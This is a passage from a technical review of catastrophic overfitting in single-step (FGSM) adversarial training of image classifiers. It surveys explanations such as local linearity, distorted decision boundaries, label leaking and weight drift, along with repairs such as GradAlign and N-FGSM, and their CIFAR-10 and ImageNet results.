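Here z is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1, and h is a small distance. The penalty is large when the gradient changes along that direction. Twenty epochs of training with this penalty raised the ordinary network's accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for PGD training. A wider network reached 41.4%, and increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered that only to 41.1%. An attack that uses no gradients did no better than PGD, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the accuracy.

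Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented this as the opposite of the "too linear" hypothesis. It contradicts the idea that robust networks need to be more curved, but it is compatible with the idea that steepness makes networks vulnerable. The penalty may also have reduced steepness, since shrinking every gradient is one way to shrink the difference between two of them.

### Penalizing the linearization error

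Qin and colleagues measured γ while training wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using PGD attacks with different numbers of steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, and with four or more it was around 0.1. A loss of 10 means the network gives the correct label a probability of about 0.00005, so an error of that size can hide a confident misclassification. Robust accuracy was 0.0% after one- or two-step training and between 45.91% and 46.14% after training with 4, 8 or 16 steps.

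They then trained networks to keep γ small:

L(θ, x, y) + λγ + μ|g·δ*|

δ* is the perturbation at which the linear prediction is most wrong. Finding it takes several gradient steps, much like PGD, but the search can be short. With a two-step search and only the γ penalty, a network reached 44.50% accuracy under the paper's strongest attack, compared with 0.00% for two-step adversarial training. A one-step search reached only 1.60%, so this method didn't make single-step training work.

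The full method, with a longer search on CIFAR-10, reached 51.13%, against 48.79% for adversarial training on the same network. On ImageNet at 4/255, a two-step search reached 47.0%, against 39.7% for 30-step PGD training. Training took 7 hours with the two-step search and 36 hours with PGD, both on 128 Google TPU cores. At 16/255 the method had no advantage, and every network tested was below 8%.

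It isn't obvious why making a loss more linear should make it flatter. Qin and colleagues gave a reason that depends on the usual training loss. If p is the probability of the correct label, and the loss is approximately quadratic, then

|g·δ| ≤ √(2γ/p)

With p = 0.8 and γ = 0.01, no permitted perturbation has a predicted effect of more than about 0.16. Cross-entropy is a curved function of the network's scores, so the loss usually stays nearly linear only if the scores barely change. The separate steepness penalty still helped in practice, adding 1.75 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet.

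### How linear is an ordinary network?

Robust training makes networks more linear, but the 2014 explanation was about ordinarily trained networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested that explanation in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* with an algorithm that finds every point on the straight line between two images where the network passes from one linear piece to the next.

An image and its FGSM version turned out to be many linear pieces apart, although the 2014 argument, read strictly, puts them on the same piece. On MNIST, the line toward the FGSM image crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction, at the median.

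The number of pieces is weak evidence by itself, because a line with a thousand tiny bends can be almost straight. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the hypothesis needs only a reasonably constant gradient, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the way to its FGSM version. These differed by more than 250% on average, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the gradient at an image describes the network well as far as the adversarial example.

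Their result doesn't refute the part of the argument about steepness. How much the loss rises along a line depends only on the component of the gradient along that line, so the rest of the gradient can change a lot without affecting it. Thousands of small pixel changes could still add up to a large effect, even if the gradient is a poor guide to the best combination of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur said their finding falsified the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation, which is fair if that assumption is that the gradient is constant.

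They also found that networks trained for robustness, including PGD-trained ones, had up to five times fewer linear pieces. This agrees with the curvature measurements, though they couldn't tell whether having fewer pieces causes robustness or results from it.

### Does a random start work by shortening the perturbation?

If FGSM training fails because the linear approximation breaks down, anything that keeps the approximation accurate should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed that a random start keeps it accurate simply by shortening the perturbation.

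Their calculation follows one pixel. Its change starts at a random value between −ε and ε. Suppose the gradient's sign is positive, so the attack adds α and cuts the result back to ε if necessary. A fraction α/(2ε) of pixels end at the limit, and the rest are spread evenly between α − ε and ε. The average squared change is

(α/2ε)·ε² + (1/2ε)·∫ t² dt, with t running from α − ε to ε

which simplifies to

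−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3

A negative sign gives the same answer. For the recommended step of α = 1.25ε, the mean squared change per pixel is 0.79ε², so the root-mean-square change is about 0.89ε. For α = 2ε, the root-mean-square change is exactly ε, the same as for plain FGSM. In the original experiments at ε = 8/255, training collapsed with the longer step but not with the shorter one.

Shorter perturbations help because the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's overall length and depends less on the largest change to any pixel. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took perturbations that changed every pixel by 8/255 and set some of those changes to zero, which reduced the overall length but left the largest change the same. The error fell with the length in both ordinary and PGD-trained networks.

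If only the perturbation's length matters, plain FGSM with a slightly smaller step should do as well as FGSM with a random start. At ε = 8/255, a length of 0.89ε corresponds to a step of about 7/255. They trained networks with this step, stopping early if a collapse began, and tested them at the full 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 36.35 ± 1.74% |
| FGSM, step 7/255 | 45.35 ± 0.48% |
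| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 45.60 ± 0.19% |

Reducing the step size by 1/255 without a random start gave the same benefit as using one. The smaller step is only a partial remedy, because the network then never trains on perturbations in the outer part of the ball, where it must also be robust.

Shorter perturbations don't fully explain why random starts help, however. In their experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255 and random-start training up to 9/255. Shortening the perturbation to 0.89 of its length should, by itself, have raised the limit only to about 6.8/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, the random-start network collapsed after about three epochs and ended with 0.1% accuracy under PGD, whereas plain FGSM training reached 20.6% despite its longer perturbations. They ran each method only once and didn't explain the difference.

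More direct counterevidence came in 2022. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) added noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, took a full FGSM step of ε from the noisy image, and clipped nothing. The root-mean-square change was about 1.53ε, far larger than plain FGSM's, yet the networks didn't collapse. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, also prevented the collapse by adding noise to the image and keeping the FGSM step at full size.

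Both teams rejected the length explanation but kept the underlying idea of local linearity. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss after training and found it distorted for plain and random-start FGSM but smooth for their own method. Niu and colleagues found that noise kept the gradient more constant around each image. Three other common ways of altering training images, such as pasting part of one picture into another, neither steadied the gradient in this way nor prevented the collapse. A short perturbation is probably one of several ways to keep FGSM accurate.

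### Gradient alignment

To follow local linearity during training, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a simpler measure than γ. Gradient alignment is the average of

cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) )

over images x and random points x + η in their balls. It is 1 if the gradient always keeps its direction and about 0 if the gradients at the two points are nearly perpendicular. Computing it takes two gradients per image and no search. It also ignores the size of the gradients, so it measures only constancy and not steepness.

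In their FGSM run that collapsed around epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time. For more than twenty epochs before that, a single step had solved the inner problem almost perfectly, with the average loss under PGD never more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

This explains why FGSM accuracy rises while PGD accuracy vanishes. After alignment drops, the network is in the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017.

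But two things that happen in the same epoch could have a common cause, or robustness could fall first. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, took measurements several times per epoch. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. This order fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation. Pan's measure isn't gradient alignment, but they had found that the two move together very closely. *SORA* found simultaneous drops in robustness and in another estimate of local curvature across several architectures and datasets.

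One experiment conflicts with this explanation. In *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, Sivashankar and Selvam (2021) trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 16/255. Its robustness kept improving well after alignment had fallen, then declined, and later recovered while alignment stayed near zero. When they forced alignment to stay high, robustness never declined. They concluded that high alignment is probably sufficient to prevent the collapse but not necessary. However, the network was too small to perform well, and they attacked it with only ten PGD steps on 1,000 images. Ten steps may be too few for a reliable attack when the loss is very nonlinear, so some of the recovered robustness could be due to masking.

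### A collapse caused by one filter

Deep networks are hard to inspect, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for the smallest network that would collapse. They found one with a single convolutional layer of four 3-by-3 filters, followed by rectified linear units and an output layer. When they trained it with FGSM at ε = 10/255, it collapsed around epoch 6, in the same pattern as the 18-layer network.

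One of the four filters had turned into something close to a Laplace filter, a standard edge detector. In its textbook form, this filter multiplies a pixel by 4 and subtracts its four nearest neighbors, so the result is about zero in smooth areas of the image. Independent noise doesn't cancel this way, and the filter multiplies its typical size by √(4² + 4), or about 4.5. The filter therefore suppresses most of the picture and amplifies the kind of pixel-by-pixel change that an attacker can make.

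Because the network uses rectified linear units, this sensitivity changes the gradient. A unit with a negative input passes no gradient back to the image. On a clean image, the edge filter's outputs were mostly negative, so it contributed to the gradient in only a few places. When random noise within the budget was added, nearly half were positive, so the gradient came from largely different parts of the image.

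For a network with a single filter and separate patches, Andriushchenko and Flammarion derived a simple formula for the alignment. If every patch has equal weight in the output, it comes to

(patches active in both images) / √(active in the clean image × active in the noisy image)

As an invented example, suppose 18 of 900 patches are active in the clean image and 450 in the noisy one, with 9 active in both. The alignment is 9/√(18 × 450), or 0.1.

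After the collapse, the edge filter kept its shape but grew much larger, as did the weights on its output, until it dominated the network. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. Niu and colleagues repeated the experiment and again found a Laplace-like filter after plain FGSM training, but none after training with noise.

The four-filter network shows that the collapse doesn't require depth or a huge number of weights. It's less clear whether deep networks fail in the same way, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

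### Why FGSM training starts out well

FGSM training works for a while because a new network's gradients are already well aligned. The 18-layer network's gradient alignment was 0.85 before training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved a version of this for one-layer convolutional networks with random weights, no biases, and very many filters and patches. Writing w for a random filter and z for a random image patch, they showed that the alignment is at least the larger of 0.5 and

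1 − √2·( E[ exp( −(w·z/‖w‖)²/ε² ) ] )^(1/2)

The term w·z/‖w‖ is the filter's response to the patch, scaled to a filter of length 1. Random filters usually respond much more strongly to the image than to noise of size ε, so the exponential is small and the bound is close to 1. Few units therefore switch on or off, and the gradient hardly changes. The floor of 0.5 holds for any ε because random noise is as likely to strengthen a filter's response as to weaken it, so an active unit stays active at least half the time.

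The proof applies only to the network before training begins. It explains why FGSM is a good attack at first, but not why training later leads to weights against which FGSM works poorly. The edge filter illustrates such weights, since it responds weakly to the clean image and strongly to noise.

### GradAlign

If FGSM needs aligned gradients, the training loss can ask for them directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion subtracted the cosine from its ideal value of 1 and added the shortfall to the FGSM loss with a weight λ:

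L(θ, x + δ_FGSM, y) + λ·[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

The penalty, called GradAlign, uses one random point η per image, redrawn each time, and needs no search for the worst point. Using the FGSM point instead of a random one made no substantial difference. A network can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking its gradients, as it can with CURE, because the cosine divides by the lengths of both gradients.

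The penalty slows training because it contains derivatives with respect to the image, which training has to differentiate again with respect to the weights. This double backpropagation made training about three times slower than with plain FGSM. Niu and colleagues measured a slowdown of about four times on their hardware.

The weight λ needs a little tuning. On CIFAR-10, λ was 0.2 at ε = 8/255 and 2 at ε = 16/255. At the larger budget, any value between 0.25 and 4 came close to the best result, while some runs collapsed below that range and robustness slowly declined above it.

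Combining FGSM training with other gradient penalties gave similar results at 8/255: 46.69% with a penalty on the gradient's size and 47.25% with CURE's penalty, compared with 47.58% for GradAlign. The results differed more at 16/255, where GradAlign gave 28.88% and CURE's penalty gave 25.38%. Penalizing the gradient's size gave an average of 13.64% with a standard deviation of 11 points, which suggests that some of those runs collapsed. That penalty alone was evidently not enough to reliably prevent collapse at the larger radius.

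Training on clean images with the GradAlign penalty, but without FGSM, did not significantly improve robustness. Of these experiments, this one most clearly separates the two meanings of "linear". Keeping the gradient's direction constant makes FGSM a good attack, but the network still has to train on that attack to become less steep. CURE and the γ penalty of Qin and colleagues could produce robustness without adversarial training because they also act on the gradient's size. Later work has continued to use local linearity. For example, *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) bases its penalty on the error of the linear approximation and combines it with a scaled attack step.

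### Collapse in "free" and two-step training

The other fast methods also collapsed once Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised the perturbation budget. The table gives the methods' CIFAR-10 results under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts, averaged over five training runs without early stopping.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
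| FGSM, random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| "Free", m = 8 | 77.92% | 45.90% | 48.10% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

Random-start training was at 0% by ε = 10/255. "Free" and two-step training lasted longer but failed by 16/255. The two-step average of 9.92% has a standard deviation of 14 points, so some of the five networks must have stayed robust while others lost nearly all their robustness. Niu and colleagues got a similar result, 11.78% with a standard deviation of 13 points.

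Two-step training had mixed results even at 8/255. It worked for Wang and Zhang in 2018 but failed completely for Qin and colleagues a year later. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspected that their success came partly from the cyclic learning-rate schedule, which ends training early enough to avoid some collapses. They also used plain sign steps of ε/2, whereas Qin and colleagues used a different optimizer for the attack. A second gradient seems to make the collapse less likely without removing its cause.

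GradAlign prevented the collapse at every perturbation budget tested, including 32/255. At that budget the network classified only 23% of clean images correctly, and the experiment was just a check. GradAlign also prevented collapse over 200 epochs of training at 8/255. Robust accuracy still declined slightly in the longer runs, so the penalty doesn't prevent robust overfitting. GradAlign didn't help at small budgets, where FGSM training doesn't collapse anyway.

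Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower, as usual. At 8/255, it was 44.54% for the GradAlign networks and 42.80% for the random-start ones. (With the longer training of a 2026 benchmark, GradAlign reached 47.99%, according to Pan.) GradAlign thus gains less than two percentage points at 8/255 for three times the computation, and the case for it rests mainly on its results at larger perturbations.

Single-step training with GradAlign was still more than four points behind ten-step training at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. On SVHN at 8/255, it had 42.08% accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.28% for two-step training and 52.08% for ten-step training, although none of the three had collapsed.

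## 2021 to 2026: what changes in the network when robustness collapses

Forcing the loss gradient to stay aligned around each image prevents catastrophic overfitting, so the breakdown of local linearity is at least close to the cause. But this doesn't explain why the loss can stay nearly linear around each image for twenty epochs and then become so nonlinear within a few hundred updates. Since 2021, researchers have looked for the reason in the boundaries between classes, the features of the training images, the label that FGSM uses, and the path of the weights during training.

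### Wrong answers on the way to the FGSM image

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with the random-start recipe. They tested points on the straight line from each image to its FGSM version. After the collapse, the network often classified both ends of the line correctly but misclassified points in between. FGSM jumps over those points, while PGD takes smaller steps and can find them. The loss in the earlier one-pixel example has the same shape.

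They called this decision boundary distortion. To measure it, they took the images that the network classified correctly both before and after FGSM, tested 100 points along the line between each image and its FGSM version, and counted the images misclassified at one or more points. In a 200-epoch run, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD dropped. It disappeared around epoch 45, when the network recovered, then returned around epoch 72 and lasted for the rest of the run. Distortion never appeared in two-step PGD training.

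Kim and colleagues blamed the collapse on the fixed length of the FGSM step. They kept the step's direction, but for each image they tested several evenly spaced points along it, starting with the image itself, and trained on the first one the network misclassified, or on the end point if it misclassified none. These networks didn't collapse. They ended with 31% to 32% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.0% for ordinary random-start FGSM training and 39.4% for seven-step PGD training.

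This method also shortens the average perturbation, which can prevent a collapse by itself. So, as a control, they gave every image the same perturbation budget, set in each epoch to the average from their own method. That run still collapsed, so it evidently matters which images get the shorter perturbations. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) split the CIFAR-10 training images into groups by input gradient size and trained a network on each group. As the step size increased, the networks trained on the images with the largest gradients collapsed first.

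*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) tracks a collapse under plain FGSM training batch by batch. The network stayed robust for about 140 batches. Over the next 250 or so, accuracy under PGD fell to zero, and the nearest adversarial examples moved much closer to the images. FGSM perturbations of every length were still about equally harmless at this stage. A stretch of misclassified points developed along the FGSM direction only over the next 400 batches, while the input gradient grew quickly. Accuracy was then lowest at about 20% of the full FGSM step.

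In this run, the distortion appeared after the loss of robustness, so it can't have been the cause. Kim and colleagues saw the two happen at the same time, but they used a random start, and the order may depend on the training setup.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained networks with one step of DeepFool, an attack whose step length varies from image to image. This training collapsed too at 8/255, but slowly, between epoch 36 and about epoch 65. The training perturbations became too short to fool the network. DeepFool calculates its step length by dividing a gap between class scores by the size of a gradient, so a steeper network produces a shorter step, and the input gradient grew during this collapse. No misclassified stretch appeared, and longer perturbations always did more damage than shorter ones.

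Distorted boundaries are therefore only one way for a single-step attack to fail. In both collapses, the training attack stopped finding harmful points, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli acknowledged that the geometry doesn't explain why.

### Causing a collapse by changing the data

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, argued that watching networks collapse would never reveal the cause, and that researchers needed to make it happen where it normally doesn't. They gave each class y in CIFAR-10 a fixed pattern v(y), in which every pixel value is +1 or −1, and added a faint copy to every image of that class:

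x̃ = x + β·v(y)

The patterns are far easier to learn than the appearance of cats or trucks, and β determines how useful they are under attack. If β is much larger than ε, an attacker can't cancel the pattern, and a network can be robust using the pattern alone. If β is much smaller than ε, the attacker can erase the pattern, so the network has to rely on the picture. When the two are about equal, the pattern helps but isn't quite enough, so a robust network has to combine it with the picture.

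Plain FGSM training on unmodified CIFAR-10 doesn't collapse at ε = 4/255 or 6/255. When the added pattern's strength β was close to ε, training collapsed at both budgets, and accuracy under PGD fell to zero. Patterns much weaker or much stronger than ε didn't cause the collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated this with other datasets, a wider network, an ℓ2 budget and randomly drawn patterns. This is some of the best causal evidence in the literature on the collapse, because they could turn the failure on and off by changing one thing about the data.

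They then examined what the networks had learned, using β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255. They tested each network on images with the right patterns, with no patterns, and with patterns from the wrong classes. An ordinarily trained network was almost perfect on images with the right patterns and no better than chance on images without them, so it had ignored the pictures. A PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the pictures. The FGSM-trained network behaved like the PGD-trained one until about epoch 8, when its robustness collapsed. Its accuracy on images without patterns then dropped, and it behaved much like the ordinarily trained network.

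Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the image, averaged over 100 training images. The curvature rose steeply before epoch 8 under both FGSM and PGD training. It then leveled off under PGD, but under FGSM it ended up 100 times as high. The researchers proposed that a network has to become more nonlinear to combine the patterns with the pictures. PGD accounts for the added curvature, so training limits it, whereas FGSM misses it by assuming a linear loss. Once the loss is curved enough, FGSM stops finding harmful perturbations, so training no longer rewards the harder features and the network goes back to relying on the easy ones.

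To test this, they removed from each picture its component along the directions of the patterns, then added the patterns back. A linear classifier could now use the patterns without interference from the picture, so the network did not need to combine the two. Curvature stayed low, and robustness did not collapse at any combination of β and ε they tried.

This explanation is less certain for ordinary photographs, because nobody has identified which of their features would act like the added patterns. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues were confident that features are the most likely cause in general. In support, they found that curvature rises in the same two phases on unmodified CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They also removed the fine, high-frequency detail from the images, which raised the accuracy of plain FGSM training under PGD from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% of PGD training on the same images.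 At 16/255, however, robust accuracy stayed at 0.0% even without that detail, so high-frequency detail can be only part of the explanation.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, measured how much a network relies on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. For each pair of classes, they compared which features contributed to the correct class's score on attacked images, then summed the similarities. In standard multi-step training, the total peaked at 25.6, when the network was most robust. After a collapse in single-step training, it was 2.1, so the network had lost almost all of its shared features. They suggested that forgetting these features is part of the mechanism of collapse. The loss may equally be a result of the collapse, since ordinarily trained networks, which were never robust,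 also score well below adversarially trained ones.

### Does the network read the label again?

The collapsed networks of Kim and colleagues showed the main symptom of label leaking, classifying 84.5% of clean test images correctly but 95.1% of FGSM images. When the researchers attacked only the images that the network already classified correctly and left the rest unchanged, accuracy was 84.4%. Nearly 11 percentage points of the FGSM accuracy therefore came from images that the network misclassified until an attack using the true label altered them. Lin, Yu and Liu, in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, described individual training examples of this kind, whose loss falls under an attack that should raise it.

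He and colleagues tested label reading more directly. They gave every image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation as if that label were correct, and counted how often the network then predicted it. Guessing would match the random label 10% of the time, and FGSM should lower that rate because it moves an image away from whichever label it uses. After the collapse, the rate was about 40% for a network trained at 8/255 and more than 90% for one trained at 16/255, which means the second network predicted the attack's label almost regardless of the image.

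They also attacked one test image ten times, using a different class as the label each time, and gradually lengthened the step. Short steps could still fool the network. As the step approached the full ε, the network began to predict whichever class the attack had used, whether or not it was the correct one.

This seems to contradict Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, who described the perturbations after a collapse as pointing in meaningless directions. They cited the fact that the perturbations had become high-frequency noise and no longer resembled the added patterns, even though the network was relying on those patterns. But they didn't test whether the noise carried a signal that this particular network had learned to recognize, which it can do even if it looks meaningless to a person. The random-label result at 16/255 is hard to explain if the perturbation is merely harmless, because the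 network would then still predict what is in the picture.

He and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that detects the signal. The first layer of their 18-layer network has 64 channels, each the output of one filter. They ranked the channels by how much their outputs varied on FGSM images and deleted the top one. In a collapsed network, this cut accuracy under FGSM from 99.3% to 13.0% and changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The same deletion lowered accuracy under FGSM by only 2.6 points in a network that hadn't collapsed. The most variable channels also had filters that respond to high-frequency detail, much like the edge filter in the four-filter network of 2020.

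Deleting the channel didn't make the network robust right away. With further training, robustness to PGD returned quickly and lasted for some epochs before collapsing again. Since the network could collapse without the channel, the problem probably doesn't start there.

If label information in the perturbation causes the collapse, removing it should help. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reported that, after a collapse, the label information in some images' perturbations also works on other images. Its method, LIET, computes an FGSM pattern for each class on a plain gray image. Before attacking a training image, it randomly adds or subtracts the pattern for that image's class, so that the final perturbation is a less reliable guide to the label. LIET also penalizes differences between the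 network's predictions on the clean and attacked images. Such penalties can stabilize training by themselves, so LIET's success only partly supports the theory.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a fixed pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the trained network gives a chosen answer for any image containing the trigger. A related technique makes data "unlearnable" by adding patterns to all the images while keeping their true labels, so that a network learns the patterns and does badly on clean images. Zhao and colleagues regard FGSM perturbations as weak triggers of this kind, produced by the network itself. They call the triggers weak because a collapsed network still classifies clean images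 reasonably well.

They trained with a random start at 16/255, kept a running average of the FGSM perturbations for each class, and added a loss term that pushed each new perturbation away from its class average. The term raised the final network's accuracy under 50-step PGD from 0.00% to 21.00%, and accuracy with the term was 14.76% under AutoAttack. This is decent evidence that something common to a class's perturbations matters, although the term may simply make the perturbations more varied.

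Their other main measurement fits less well. Before the collapse, the perturbations for different classes formed separate groups, and afterward the groups overlapped almost completely. If each class had acquired a strong trigger of its own, one would expect the opposite. Zhao and colleagues took the overlap as a sign that a separate pathway for adversarial images now dominated the gradient. A faint class pattern could still exist underneath the noise, but the overlap is not evidence of one.

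These findings largely revive the 2016 idea of label leaking, and the random-label test is far more direct evidence of it than high accuracy under FGSM. The new claim is that label reading causes the loss of robustness, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the experiments of He and colleagues, random-label accuracy rose gradually after the collapse. At 8/255 it never got much above 40%, although robustness to PGD had gone completely. Wang and Zhang found that single-step training toward the least likely class also failed, although that attack can at most hint at the true label. The network may well learn to read labels because FGSM has already stopped being harmful.

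### How the weights get there

Gradient descent ignores how a change in the weights will alter the next FGSM perturbation. The mixed Hessian measures how large that alteration is. It is the table of second derivatives of the loss taken once with respect to a pixel value and once with respect to a weight:

H = ∂²L / ∂x ∂θ

Each entry gives the rate at which one pixel's entry in the input gradient changes as one weight changes. After a small weight update Δθ, the input gradient is approximately

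∇ₓL(θ + Δθ, x, y) ≈ ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) + H·Δθ

If H is small, most entries of the gradient keep their signs after an update, so the next FGSM perturbation resembles the last. If H is large, one update can flip many signs, so the network has trained against a perturbation that won't recur. H differs from the curvature that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured, which involves only the image, so the two could grow at different times.

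*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2026) argues that rapid growth of the mixed Hessian causes the collapse. To prevent it, the paper proposes a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. With this penalty, single-step training didn't collapse and consistently matched or exceeded the robustness of multi-step training.

It's hard to know how much a successful remedy supports the explanation behind it. GradAlign, LIET and the backdoor team's extra term also prevent collapses, and each comes from a different explanation. A penalty that makes a network less sensitive usually reduces several kinds of sensitivity at once. The KL penalty also improved multi-step training, where collapse is much less likely, so it presumably does more than prevent collapse.

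Pan retrained a network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, saving the current weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. Most of the collapse happened between two consecutive saves, when the current weights' accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% and their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

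Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w:

w(a) = w̄ + a·(w − w̄), with a running from 0 to 1

He recomputed the attack at each point on twelve such lines, six from before the collapse and six from after. The training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. On the lines from after the collapse, 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared, mostly once a had passed about 0.6. Pan concluded that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, rather than moving to a better solution, so minimizing the loss does almost nothing to bring them back.

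This competes with the shortcut idea, that the network collapses because doing so lowers the training loss. But the comparison is not quite the right one for deciding between them, because averaged weights usually perform better than current ones, which may hide a fall in the current weights' loss during the collapse. The percentage also makes the change look somewhat smaller than it is. Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which assigns some of the target probability to wrong classes. Under the usual definition, with ten classes, a perfect prediction has a loss of about 1.44 and a uniform guess has 2.30. A change of 7.5% in a loss of 2 is about a sixth of that range, which is more than "nearly blind" suggests.

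Pan's own results also count against purely random drift. Random changes should largely cancel when the weights are averaged, but in plain FGSM training the averaged weights eventually drift too, and resetting the network to them didn't rescue the run. Pan attributed this to a persistent bias in the drift. The weight measurements don't identify the cause of that bias, but the easy features described by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues are one candidate.

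The network showed signs of instability well before the collapse. In the last 3,000 batches, the variance of the cosine between the two attack directions rose by a factor of 150 to 280, and successive values became more strongly correlated. Systems near a tipping point often behave this way because they recover increasingly slowly from small disturbances. The collapse was also staggered across images, with about 16% of the initially robust validation images losing their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. These tended to be the images where the correct class had the smallest lead over the others. Images failed in a similar order in a second run, with a rank correlation of 0.48. Images with a small lead also tend to have large loss gradients, so these may be largely the same images that made networks collapse first in the step-size experiments.

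Weak multi-step attacks can miss the collapse entirely. Pan's collapsed network kept 86% accuracy under a PGD attack with three steps of 2/255, because following the loss near the images for even a few small steps no longer led reliably to adversarial examples. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues had found an extreme case on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with added patterns, where collapsed networks withstood even their usual PGD attack and only AutoAttack exposed the collapse.

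Pan's measurements suggest that the damage is spread widely through the network. The eight parts whose weights had changed most were all in the later layers, but when Pan restored the 20% of parts that had changed most to their state before the collapse, accuracy under PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. A study by He and colleagues found a single channel in the first layer that explains the network's success against FGSM, and Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, found that earlier layers distort sooner and more than later ones. These results can be reconciled because a small change in an early filter can affect everything after it, and because Pan was trying to restore resistance to PGD rather than FGSM.

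### Where the explanations conflict, and how to test them

Most of these accounts can be true together. The need to combine easy and hard features could make the loss more curved, and a growing mixed Hessian could make successive attacks less consistent. FGSM would then stop finding harmful points, and the misclassified stretches and label reading could follow. Nobody has shown this whole sequence in a single run, and the accounts differ on where label reading occurs in the sequence and whether the collapse lowers the training loss.

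The timing of label reading would be fairly easy to check. Pan's network took about 75 batches to lose most of its robustness, so one could save the weights every 25 batches and run the random-label test on each version. Label reading could be the cause if the network starts predicting the random labels before accuracy under PGD falls, but it is a consequence if this starts afterward. One could also train on a single step toward a wrong class drawn at random for each image, because these perturbations contain almost no information about the true label. If robustness still collapsed, that would show that label reading isn't necessary for the collapse. The absence of a collapse would be harder to interpret, because random targets also make the perturbations more varied.

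One could test whether a collapse is a shortcut or random drift by restarting training many times from the same weights, saved a few hundred batches before the collapse, with the training images in a different order each time. If the collapse is a shortcut, the weights should change in similar directions across runs, and the loss on the training attack should be lower after the collapse than before. If it is random drift, the directions should differ, and the loss should stay about the same.

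The images with added patterns would suit such experiments best, because researchers can switch the collapse on or off there by changing β or by removing the overlap between patterns and pictures. They would have to run the tests afterward, on saved weights, because Pan found that adding measurements during training changes the sequence of random numbers and therefore which runs collapse.

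## 2020 to 2026: repairs and how they compare with multi-step training

Researchers began trying to prevent the collapse without an agreed explanation for it. GradAlign succeeded, but it makes training about three times slower, which uses up most of the time a single-step attack saves. Most later repairs aim to add little computation to plain FGSM training. They change the attack's starting point, the loss, the step size, or the weights.

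### Better starting points

N-FGSM, introduced by de Jorge and colleagues, adds noise of up to 2ε, takes a full FGSM step and doesn't clip the result to the budget. At ε = 8/255, a color value can therefore change by up to 24 levels, three times the budget of the attacks used in testing. Adding noise requires no extra gradient computation, so N-FGSM trains as fast as plain FGSM.

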